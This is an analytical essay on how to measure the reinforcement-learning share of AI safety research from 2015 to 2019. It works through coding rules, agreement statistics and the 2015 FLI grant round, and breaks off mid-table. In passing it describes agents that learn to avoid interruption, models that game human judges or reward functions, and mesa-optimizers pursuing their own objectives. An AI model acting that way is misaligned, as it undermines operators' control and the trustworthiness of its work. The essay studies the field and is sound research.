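# Measuring the reinforcement-learning share of AI safety research from 2015 to 2019

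## What the question asks, and the research it covers

AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause harm that their designers did not intend, and how to prevent it. In reinforcement learning (RL), one method of building such systems, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The two subjects overlapped a great deal between 2015 and 2019, when safety researchers wrote about robots that exploit loopholes in their rewards and learners that must explore without breaking things. Some people writing near the end of the period or later described its safety work as mostly about RL agents.

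The RL share depends on the corpus (the set of papers, grants or problems counted) and on what counts as RL. There seems to be no published figure for exactly this share. The nearest is from *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), which used machine clustering to group writing on AI alignment, the part of safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. Its "agent alignment" cluster, on systems that typically learn by RL, holds 567 of 3,201 clustered items, about 18%, but the items run to March 2022. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) puts 4,039 of 15,197 papers, about 27%, in clusters on reward learning, where a system has to work out what its goal should be. These counts aren't broken out for 2015–2019 either, and Toner and Acharya thought that much of the work in those clusters had motives other than safety, such as making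 robots more responsive to their users.

### A cleaning robot on six squares

As an example, a cleaning robot works on a floor of six squares, in two rows of three. It starts in the top left corner, with dirt in the top right corner and a vase on the square between them. The robot is the agent, the system that chooses actions, and each action moves it one square up, down, left or right. The designer sets the reward at minus 1 for every move and plus 10 for reaching the dirt, which ends the task.

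The straight route takes two moves, earns 10 − 2 = 8 and breaks the vase. The detour through the bottom row takes four moves and earns 10 − 4 = 6. A robot that maximises reward therefore breaks the vase, because the designer forgot to penalise breakage. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of designer's mistake misspecification. A penalty of 5 for breakage reduces the straight route's reward to 3 and makes the detour the better choice.

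The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts:

- a set of states. Here a state records the robot's square, whether the vase is whole and whether the dirt remains, which makes at most 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 states;
- a set of actions, the four moves;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the wheels slip one time in ten, a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in place with probability 0.1;
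- a reward for each step.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The sums above are for γ = 1 and wheels that never slip.

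A robot that has the full table of transitions and rewards can compute the best route without moving, which is called planning. RL is for a robot that lacks the table and has to learn by trial and error. In Q-learning, a common RL method, the robot estimates the total reward it can expect from each pair of state and action onwards. All estimates start at 0, and after each move the robot shifts the estimate part of the way, say half, towards the reward it just received plus its highest estimate for the next state. If it takes the straight route, the last move earns 10 − 1 = 9, so its estimate rises from 0 to 4.5, while the estimate for the first move drops to −0.5. On a second run, the first move leads to a state whose highest estimate is 4.5, so its target is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 and its estimate rises from −0.5 to 1.5. After many runs the estimates settle at 9 for the last move and 8 for the first,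 which matches the total worked out by hand above.

With 24 states and four actions, the 96 estimates fit in a small table. A robot that sees the room through a camera faces more possible images than any table could list, so a neural network produces the estimates or picks the actions directly, which is called deep RL.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the system observes behaviour and infers the reward that the behaviour seems to pursue. Suppose a person cleaning the same floor takes a detour around a vase. If each move lowers her reward by 1 and the detour adds two moves, breaking the vase must lower her reward by at least 2. The system cannot tell from her route whether the true figure is 2 or 2,000, and this ambiguity is a standing difficulty of the method.

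Shah's talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, which covers roughly 2018 and 2019, describes a version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) called cooperative IRL. The human knows the reward and the robot does not, so the robot has a reason to ask questions. It also has a reason to accept a shutdown, since an attempt to switch it off is evidence that it was doing badly. It is debatable whether any of this is RL, because the observer in IRL learns a reward, while an RL agent learns from one. A count of RL papers has to either include or exclude IRL papers.

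### Who did safety work, and what kind

In a statistical study of the literature, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a significant increase in research activity from 2015. In June 2016, early in that rise, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford jointly published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda on accidents in machine learning with cleaning robots among its examples. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed it as a set of concrete objectives for keeping RL agents and other systems robust, and explained that it emphasized RL because RL was then the most promising framework for building artificial agents.

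Shah's talk gives a fair picture of the specialist groups a few years later. He was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and he lists CHAI, the laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, and the organisation Ought as working on the specification problem, the difficulty of writing down what a system should do in every situation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had a different programme, which it called embedded agency. The standard RL picture separates the agent from its environment. MIRI's researchers asked what changes when the agent is part of the world it acts on, as a real robot is part of the room it cleans. Their work starts from the RL picture in order to criticise it, and it need not involve training an RL agent.

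A much larger body of machine-learning research on reliability surrounded these groups. Most of it concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that a vision system reads as a speed limit. Toner and Acharya count 6,154 papers in clusters on robustness, their largest group, which is dominated by work on adversarial examples. Shah mentions the topic in one sentence near the end of his talk. He thought it relevant to alignment but could not say where it belonged on his map. Both descriptions of the field are reasonable, but they would give very different shares for reinforcement learning.

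The work above is all technical. Policy researchers study what governments, companies and courts should do about AI, and ethicists study which values and whose interests should count. For the cleaning robot, the technical question is how to make it spare a vase that the reward leaves out. A policy researcher would ask who must test the robot before sale and who pays for the vase. An ethicist would ask whose wish the robot should follow if one housemate loves the vase and the other wants it gone.

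Authors define AI safety research differently. Toner and Acharya use "AI safety" for technical research and exclude legal, political and social work. Riedel and Deibel, who published a database of safety research in December 2020, include "meta" topics as well as technical ones. Kenton and colleagues leave malicious use and the unfair distribution of benefits to other papers. They also separate the technical challenge of alignment from the normative choice of a target (one user, a company or all of humanity), though they report that the philosopher Iason Gabriel doubts anyone can work on the two separately. Juric and colleagues found a severe lack of research on concrete AI policies at the time, but including policy work still lowers any RL share because policy papers rarely study an RL agent.

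### The claim that safety work leaned on agents

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made the best-known version of the claim in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019). They wrote that safety analyses usually combine one safety issue with one paradigm for an AI agent. Their example is interruptibility (whether an operator can halt a system without the system learning to avoid the halt), which researchers had studied for RL agents. In their conclusion they reported a growing concern that the dominant paradigm "for a large proportion of AI safety research" was too narrow. They described this paradigm as RL systems that act in discrete time steps, go through separate training and test phases, learn by gradient methods and optimise a utility function.

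The 2019 passage gives no number for "usually" or "a large proportion". It credits the concern to two online pieces from 2018, one of them by Krakovna, who had explained the appeal of RL two years before. It also quotes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as dealing with "either RL agents or supervised learning systems". Supervised learning means learning from labelled examples, as an image classifier does, so even that agenda, with its cleaning robot, was only partly about RL. The passage is good evidence of how informed insiders saw the field, but it doesn't show whether the large proportion was a third or three quarters.

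Two years later, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that researchers had mostly discussed alignment on the assumption of a "delegate agent", one that acts in the world on a person's behalf, often physically. They went through the earlier reviews and noted that *Concrete Problems* drew its harms from physical accidents, and that DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments much like the six squares above, assumed an agent that moves about. This supports the "agents" half of the claim better than the "RL" half, because they contrast systems that act with systems that only produce text, and they put RL agents that play text-based games in the second group.

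Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. The closest thing to a rival account is a passage in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on tuning language models to human preferences. It describes earlier alignment research as "rather abstract", made up of theoretical results, small synthetic domains and training on public language datasets, and doesn't mention agents as the common thread. But its examples fit the account centred on agents better than its labels do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* is one of the synthetic domains. The theoretical example is a 2015 paper on corrigibility, which is about whether an agent that maximises utility will let people correct it or shut it down. One of the two language examples, from 2019, used RL to tune a language model, so RL was the method and a text generator was the object of study. Both retrospective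 accounts also come from papers about language systems, whose authors had reason to stress how different the earlier work was.

### Why the number is worth having

*Concrete Problems* rests on the assumption, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues quote and question, that "similar issues are likely to arise for other kinds of AI systems". If it is right, a gridworld result about a robot and a vase also applies to a system that writes text, and the RL share of early safety work is only of historical interest. Otherwise, the share indicates how much of that work must be redone for other systems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted a survey of system characteristics partly for this reason and partly to find neglected areas that a field favouring one paradigm would miss.

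Measuring the share could also help newcomers. *Researching Alignment Research* describes a field that shares ideas quickly and across many media, which makes it opaque to young researchers trying to enter. A newcomer who hears that early safety work "was all RL" could skip the theory, interpretability and robustness work of the same years. A count would show whether that impression is right.

### One numerator, several shares

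The RL share is the number of RL items divided by the number of all items in the corpus, so it depends on which research the corpus includes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 papers study RL agents. If the corpus is the 100 papers that a few specialist safety groups wrote, including those 40, the share is 40/100 = 40%. Adding 300 papers on adversarial examples and interpretability, none about RL agents, lowers the share to 40/400 = 10%.

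The unit counted can also change RL's share within a single corpus. If ten grants total $2 million and four of them are RL grants of $50,000 each, RL has 40% of the grants but 10% of the money. The count also depends on the definition of RL, since a reader who includes inverse RL and planning will count more items than one who requires an agent that learns from reward. A usable count therefore needs a codebook, the written rules by which a reader assigns each item to a category.

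Real corpora differ at least as much as the invented ones. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify the papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The model marked 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as AI safety. With only nine papers, one more or one fewer in a category changes its share by about 11 percentage points. None of the post's 17 safety subdomains is reinforcement learning.

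Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers. Riedel and Deibel collected about 360 items from 2016–2020, aiming for complete coverage of organisations with a significant safety focus. The two collections are similar in size but differ in content. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic indexes for words such as "safe" and "robust", and their largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers in data. A peer-reviewed method for learning from mislabelled images would fit their review but not Riedel and Deibel's, which requires a motive connected with transformative AI. Riedel and Deibel's wider collection can include an essay about RL agents from an alignment forum, whereas Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded forum posts.

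## How to decide whether a project is about RL agents

"About RL" can refer to the system a paper makes claims about, the method it uses, or the example it gives to show why the problem matters. In the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, all three involve the same RL agent. In safety papers from 2015 to 2019 they often differ, so two careful readers can count the same papers and get different shares.

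### Object, method and example

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies RL agents themselves, and whether an agent that people sometimes override will learn to avoid the interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may learn from this to stay indoors and sort boxes, which isn't what the designer wanted.

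Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, the method from the cleaning-robot example, updates as if the best next action will follow, even if an operator then forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the estimate for the action that really comes next, so forced actions affect what the robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again, provided it keeps trying every action often enough. Sarsa needs a simple modification to do the same. These results are about RL agents, even though they come from mathematical proof.

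Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did the reverse in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using RL to study something else. They took language models already trained to predict text, collected people's judgments of which outputs were better, and used RL to train the models towards the preferred ones. For continuing a text in a positive or descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for good results. For summaries, after 60,000 comparisons, the models copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that this exploited simple rules of thumb the judges used. These findings are all about what language models write.

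A paper can also use RL only as an example. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with a textbook vacuum robot. If the designer rewards it for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. The theory that follows is about cooperative IRL in general. *Concrete Problems* uses its cleaning robot in a similar way.

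### A codebook with separate fields

The codebook below is original. A reader fills it in from a paper's title and abstract, and reads the introduction if these don't make clear what the paper studies.

- **Keyword:** yes if the title or abstract contains the phrase "reinforcement learning". A search program can do this. "Inverse reinforcement learning" is a hit because it contains the phrase.
- **Object:** the kind of system that the main claims concern. The options are an RL agent, another decision-maker, a predictor or generator (such as an image classifier or a language model), a reasoner, and learned systems in general.
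- **Method:** how the authors got their results, for instance by RL training, supervised learning, planning or proof. A paper can have several methods.
- **Example:** the scenario that motivates the work. It has no effect on any count.

The strict count includes a paper if it studies an RL agent, meaning a system that learns or optimises its behaviour from a reward it receives and whose actions change the situations it faces later. The broad count adds other systems that choose actions over time to pursue a reward or utility, including robots that infer a person's reward, planners that know the reward from the start, game players, and idealised agents that nobody could build.

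A useful test for the object field is to imagine the project with a different method. Ziegler and colleagues could have tuned their models without RL and still asked whether the summaries pleased people, so RL was only their method. *Safely Interruptible Agents* is about RL agents, because it would have no theorem if its agents did not learn from reward. The test is harder to apply to grants, because abstracts such as those from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round describe planned work, and the object may change once the work begins.

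### Nine papers

Six more papers complete a small set for trying out the codebook. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers then used supervised learning to train a neural network to give each clip a total reward that fitted these choices. If the network gives one clip a total of 3 and the other 2, it predicts a person will prefer the first with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 73%. An RL algorithm then trained the agent on the predicted rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

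*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced small test environments for RL agents. In each one, the agent observes a reward but not the "performance function", which measures what the designers want. In one environment, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, but the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. The performance function subtracts another 10 for that. Two deep RL agents learned to collect the reward quite well but did poorly on the performance functions.

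Two of the 2016 papers contain no agent of this kind. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) constructed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and they require that no trader with limited risk and a strategy that can be computed quickly enough can make unlimited profits.

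*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) estimates how often a predictor errs on new, unlabelled data. The method assumes that the input has three parts that are independent of one another given the true label. If predictions from the three parts usually agree, the predictor is probably accurate.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. In one example, the agents are asked where to go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first points out that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each agent tries to win, and the hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

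Finally, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) is about learned models that are themselves optimisers, which it calls mesa-optimizers. Training searches for a model that does well on some objective, and the resulting model might run its own search with a different objective.

The codes in this table come from a single pass through the rules above, and no second reader has checked them.

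| Paper | Object | Method | Keyword | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong (2016) | RL agents | Proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) | Robot that infers a person's reward | Game theory, planning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) | Reasoner about mathematics | Proof | No | No | No |
| Steinhardt and Liang (2016) | Predictors | Statistics | No | No | No |
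| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | RL agents | Deep RL, supervised learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leike and colleagues (2017) | RL agents | Test environments, deep RL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irving and colleagues (2018) | Players of a debate game | Complexity theory, image experiment | No | No | Yes |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) | Learned systems in general | Conceptual analysis | No | No | No |
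| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Language models | RL, reward learning | Yes | No | No |

The strict count is 3 of 9, while the keyword and broad counts are both 5 of 9. These shares can't be used to estimate the RL share of the field, because the set is hand-picked and weighted toward borderline cases. The keyword and broad counts have the same total but include different papers. Only the keyword count includes the language-model paper, and only the broad count includes the debate paper.

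### The hard cases

Cooperative IRL belongs in the broad count only, because the strict count requires learning from reward and the robot never observes the reward. It watches what the person does, updates its belief about what she wants, and acts on that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the best pair of policies for person and robot can be found by solving a planning problem, with some of the state hidden, for a single imaginary coordinator. There is still a decent case for the strict count. The robot's payoff is the person's reward, which it tries to maximise over many steps, and Christiano and colleagues describe their own method, which counts as strict, as a special case of cooperative IRL.

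"AI Safety via Debate" is a closer case. The agents take turns, each statement changes what the opponent has to answer, and winning works as a reward. Irving and colleagues suggest training them by self-play (having a system play against copies of itself), as AlphaZero did for Go. A reader could well call the debaters RL agents. But the paper's main claims are about ideal debaters. It proves that optimal debaters could settle a very large class of questions for a judge with limited time, however they came to be optimal. It also separates debate from single-agent RL, ranking training set-ups by the number of moves before the judge decides, with supervised learning at zero, single-agent RL at one, and debate at two or more. The paper therefore gets a yes only in the broad count.

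The mesa-optimizer paper could be included because mesa-optimizers have objectives, the paper's second main question is what those objectives will be, and an RL agent could be a mesa-optimizer. But the argument covers any learned algorithm that runs an optimisation, even a program that searches once for the best answer and then stops, without acting in a changing situation. This is probably the least secure "no" in the table, because a reader who thinks the risk only matters for systems that act in the world would code the paper as broad.

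*Logical Induction* seems easier to classify because it says its algorithm is not for making decisions, which excludes it under both definitions. The best argument for including it is that MIRI, where it was written, studied ideal agents, and an agent needs to reason well to act well. A count of research programmes could include the paper for that reason, but a count of papers shouldn't, since any work on perception or memory would then count as RL as soon as someone hoped to use it in an agent.

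*AI Safety Gridworlds* is about RL agents even by a strict standard, because it writes its problems as MDPs and tests deep RL agents on them. The environments don't require a learner, though, and anything that can output "left" or "right" can be tested in them. The paper is also an example of how a method can influence which problems get studied. It leaves out interpretability, scalable oversight and several other safety problems, and explains that these were harder to express as gridworlds, not less important.

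A paper on adversarial images, like the altered stop signs of the previous section, would get the same codes as Steinhardt and Liang's, because a classifier gives one answer per image and its answer doesn't affect the next image. If the attacker instead fooled an RL agent's camera, the object would be an RL agent and the paper would be strict. Ordinary image papers affect the share only through whether they are included in the corpus. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how conference papers treat racial harm, codes attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research and attacks on language models or agents as safety. Under that rule, most of the 2015–2019 literature on adversarial images would drop out of the denominator.

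### Language models that learn by RL

Researchers rarely trained language models by RL in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues remarked that most work on reward learning had used simulated environments. In those years, a paper that trained something by RL was nearly always about an agent in a game or a simulator, so a reader could usually tell from the method what the paper studied.

A mention of "reinforcement learning" in an abstract no longer shows that a paper is about RL agents, because RL is now an ordinary way to train language models. Formally, a language model is an RL agent if one treats each word as an action, the text so far as the state, and the judges' rating as the reward. But when the model writes a summary, it produces all the text itself, with no outside response between the first word and the last, and the research was meant to find out whether people liked the result. The codebook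 follows this second view and does not count such models as RL agents. Switching to the first view would raise the strict count in the table from 3 to 4 of 9.

More recent systems are harder to sort. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), two language-model agents train together in a game that rewards both when the answer is safe and does not refuse a harmless request. They meet the codebook's first condition because each has to respond to the other, and the second because they learn from reward. But the aim is a chatbot that gives good answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has language models play the 2017 gridworlds as text. The prompts give the model its grid, identity and available actions, but leave out the goals and rewards so that the model would not recognise a famous test and imitate safe behaviour. The model acts in an environment, but whether it learns from reward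 depends on whether training before the test counts.

This choice matters little to the 2015–2019 total because it affects so few papers. If two papers in a corpus of 100 are like Ziegler and colleagues', reclassifying them changes the share by two percentage points. The choice matters more for a corpus that runs past 2019, such as the one in *Researching Alignment Research*, which ends in 2022. Hindsight is also a risk, because a reader in 2026 knows that the 2019 experiment led to the training of chatbots and may wrongly see it as typical of its time.

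### One label or several, and what to count

The codebook allows one object per paper but several methods. A single label makes shares add up to 100% but forces a decision in mixed cases, while several labels keep more information but make the shares overlap. Silva and Oduro let papers have more than one method. Among the 2,182 papers that count as safety, 93.8% use automated metrics, 37.6% analyse the insides of models and 21.4% design attacks. These three shares alone sum to more than 150%, but a reader who saw only the last one might assume it was part of a total of 100%. In the table above, Christiano and colleagues' paper would count under both deep RL and supervised learning. One compromise is to give each label half a point, but then "half an RL paper" needs a definition.

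The measurement also needs a rule for whether to count papers, projects or authors. Christiano et al. (2017) and Ziegler et al. (2019) are two papers but might be one project, since they share three authors and both learn a reward from human comparisons. That merged project would study both RL agents and language models. Counting authors is harder still, because it requires deciding how many strict papers make someone an RL researcher. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei each co-wrote three of the nine papers, and only the 2017 one is strict. Both count as RL researchers if one strict paper is enough, but neither does if the rule requires a majority of their papers.

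Counting by author also favours large teams. The three strict papers have 16 author places but only 12 different authors, because four people each appear on two papers. Counting by dollars is difficult because papers rarely include their cost. A deep RL experiment can need thousands of hours of simulated play plus paid human judges, while the cost of a proof is mostly salaries, so RL probably has a larger share of spending than of papers. Only grants offer a direct way to check this.

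### How far two readers agree

Suppose a second reader codes the same nine papers but includes three hard cases in the strict count: cooperative IRL, debate and the language-model paper. This reader's share is 6 of 9, twice the first reader's. The two readers agree on 6 of 9 papers, or 67%, but some of this agreement would happen by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (p − c) / (1 − c). The first reader says yes to 3/9 of the papers and the second to 6/9. By chance, both would say yes with probability 3/9 × 6/9 = 2/9 and both would say no with probability 6/9 × 3/9 = 2/9, so c = 4/9. Kappa is then (6/9 − 4/9) / (1 − 4/9) = 0.4, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. On a full corpus with many easy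 papers, the two readers would do better.

Kappa can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In Silva and Oduro's study, two language models agreed on 85% of papers on each of two questions: whether the abstract mentions harm to people, and whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper. Kappa was 0.70 for the first question but only 0.46 for the second. This is because 77% of the papers met the second criterion, so chance alone produces a lot of agreement. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one answer dominates, was 0.79 for the second question. RL is a minority topic in most corpora, so anyone labeling papers for it should report raw agreement alongside kappa.

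### Correcting a share for missed and false hits

Agreement between readers doesn't show that they are right. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 papers and a reader marks 150 as strict, an observed share of 15%. Two rates describe the errors. Sensitivity is the fraction of the real strict papers that the reader marks, and specificity is the fraction of all the other papers that the reader correctly leaves unmarked. If sensitivity is 0.6, specificity is 0.97 and the true share is T, then the observed share is 0.6T + 0.03(1 − T). Solving for T gives

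true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.15 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.57 ≈ 21%.

There are about 211 strict papers. The reader found 126 of them and marked 24 other papers by mistake. The result depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.97, the same 15% would correct to 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%, because the large pool of other papers would produce many more false hits.

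More careful readers can estimate the two rates without rereading every paper by checking samples of the marked and unmarked papers. Suppose they recheck 50 of the 150 marked papers and confirm 42, which scales up to 126 correct hits. They also recheck 50 of the 850 unmarked papers and find 5 that should have counted, which scales up to 85 misses. The estimated total is then 211 papers about RL agents, and the implied sensitivity and specificity are the 0.6 and 0.97 used above. Both samples are useful because most of the correction in this example comes from the unmarked papers.

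Five papers out of 50 is a small number to rely on. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true proportion when a random sample of n items shows a proportion p:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For p = 0.1 and n = 50, the Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%. The unmarked pile could therefore contain 37 to 182 strict papers, and the true share could be 16% to 31% even if the count of 126 correct hits is exact. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 2% to 18%, and its width is zero when a sample contains no hits. With no hits, the Wilson interval still has a width above zero. In Silva and Oduro's corpus, for example, none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities, and the interval is 0 to 0.18%. The Wilson interval accounts only for sampling error, so a reader who misunderstands the codebook gets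 an equally narrow interval around a wrong number.

### Can language models do the coding?

Coding a thousand abstracts by hand is slow, so language models are an obvious substitute. Silva and Oduro's study is a useful test because they report where the automated coding went wrong. They used one model to sort 69,290 papers, accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning based on the title and abstract. They then used a longer prompt in a second pass to judge how central the concern was and fill in details. They chose models over keywords because words like "alignment" have several meanings, including lining up images.

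To check the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples of the papers to a model from a different family, using the same prompts. With the samples weighted to represent the full corpus, the two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time (κ = 0.89) and on which of the four classes it belonged to 95% of the time (κ = 0.85). This agreement is high, but two models given the same prompts can make the same mistakes.

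One author checked only the cases where the models disagreed, 131 in total across 124 papers, and agreed with the study's model in 96 of them (73%). Agreement varied a lot by question. It was 29 of 34 on whether a paper's concern was central, and 12 of 30 on the first screening. All 18 screening errors were papers that the model kept and the human would have dropped. Silva and Oduro had told the model to keep doubtful papers, so errors in that direction were expected. Some were game-theory papers that mentioned fairness only as a motivating example, a confusion that the codebook's last field is meant to prevent.

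These results don't give a sensitivity or specificity, because nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed. They also don't show how often people agree with each other, because there was only one human reader. The study also has no label for RL. My guess is that a model would do well on the keyword-like parts of an RL codebook and worse on the object field, which requires judging what a paper is mainly for. That kind of judgment had the lowest kappa in the study.

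The larger disagreements come from definitions. Silva and Oduro compared the results with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, which used a keyword search and then a language model to sort the hits. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, the study's model classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The last group included papers on conservative RL, which keeps a learner close to behaviour that its data already cover. Silva and Oduro interpret these papers as using the vocabulary of safety in another sense, but a count based on Roytburg and Miller's list would include them as RL safety research.

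## Grants: the 2015 Future of Life Institute round and later funding

Every grant in a round has a written description and a funding amount, so a round is a convenient corpus. The best-documented example from these years is the 2015 round of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

### The 2015 round

Early in 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI planned to spend about $6 million of it in a first round of grants. FLI (2015) reported in March that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million, and that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals. On 1 July, in *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced 37 winning teams. About one applicant in eight received funding, and the grants totaled about 7% of the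 amount requested.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives different totals for the round. Its web page for the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, while the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7 million and Tegmark wrote "about $7M". The higher figure fits the funding better. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, concluded that the available money would not cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000 to the planned $6 million, for a total of about $7.2 million. The lower figure might leave out money that FLI recommended but did not pay, though that is a guess. The dollar shares below use $7 million, and using $6.5 million would not change any of them by more than two percentage points.

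The round's $7 million over three years was a lot of money for the field at the time. It came to about $2.3 million a year, while Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of MIRI and of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford at about $1 million each.

The call for proposals gave a very rough expected split of the money: 50% for computer science, 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics, and 15% for education. Under computer science it listed verification (proving that a system has certain properties), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects), security, and human control, but not RL.

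Two of the rules probably lowered the RL share. Only academic and other non-profit institutions could apply, which ruled out DeepMind, whose researchers later wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*. FLI also wanted projects that other funders would pass over, and told applicants that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). A conventional RL project with a safety angle might have got money from the NSF. The round also came a year before *Concrete Problems* made RL agents the standard example.

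### 37 awards and 34 descriptions

The Future of Life Institute's page for the round describes 34 projects, without the investigators' names or the grant amounts. Its July 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, names all 37 winners. Comparing the two shows that the page leaves out the projects of André Platzer, Heather Roff and Francesca Rossi. Platzer planned to extend KeYmaera, his software for proving that cars and aircraft behave safely, to vehicles that rely on AI. Roff wanted to work out what "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons would require. Rossi planned to build ethical principles into decisions that people and machines make together.

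None of the three descriptions contains the phrase "reinforcement learning". Five of the other 34 do, so adding the missing three lowers the keyword share only from 15% to 14%.

The choice of text to search matters more. Most projects have a summary for lay readers and a technical abstract. "Reinforcement learning" appears in five of the abstracts and none of the lay summaries. The announcement page gives only links to eight of the abstracts, including two of those five, so a program that searched that page alone would find three of the 37 projects, or 8%. FLI's page for Paul Christiano's project has only the lay summary, so the codes for his project below are based on that.

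### The awards one by one

The table covers the 24 technical awards, those that aimed at a method for building AI systems or at claims about how such systems behave. The codes follow the codebook in the previous section. They come from a single reading of the descriptions, and no second reader has checked them. A question mark indicates a code that another careful reader could reasonably reverse.

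| Investigator | Project | Object | Keyword | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken | Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems | Reasoner | No | No | No |
| Christiano | Counterfactual Human Oversight | System that predicts its operator's choices | No | No | No? |
| Conitzer | How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence | System that makes moral judgments | No | No | No |
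| Dietterich | Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation | Predictors and agents | Yes | No? | Yes? |
| Ermon | Robust Probabilistic Inference Engines for Autonomous Agents | Reasoner | No | No | No |
| Evans | Inferring Human Values | System that infers preferences | No | No | Yes |
| Fallenstein | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | Idealised agents | No | No | Yes |
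| Herd | Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems | Brain-like agent | No | No? | Yes |
| Kumar | Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning | Agents that reason about changing themselves | No | No | No? |
| Li | Understanding When a Deep Network Is Going to Be Wrong | Image classifiers | No | No | No |
| Liang | Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness | Predictors | No | No | No |
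| Ouyang | Democratizing Programming | Program generator | No | No | No |
| Parkes | Mechanism Design for AI Architectures | Groups of RL and planning agents | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
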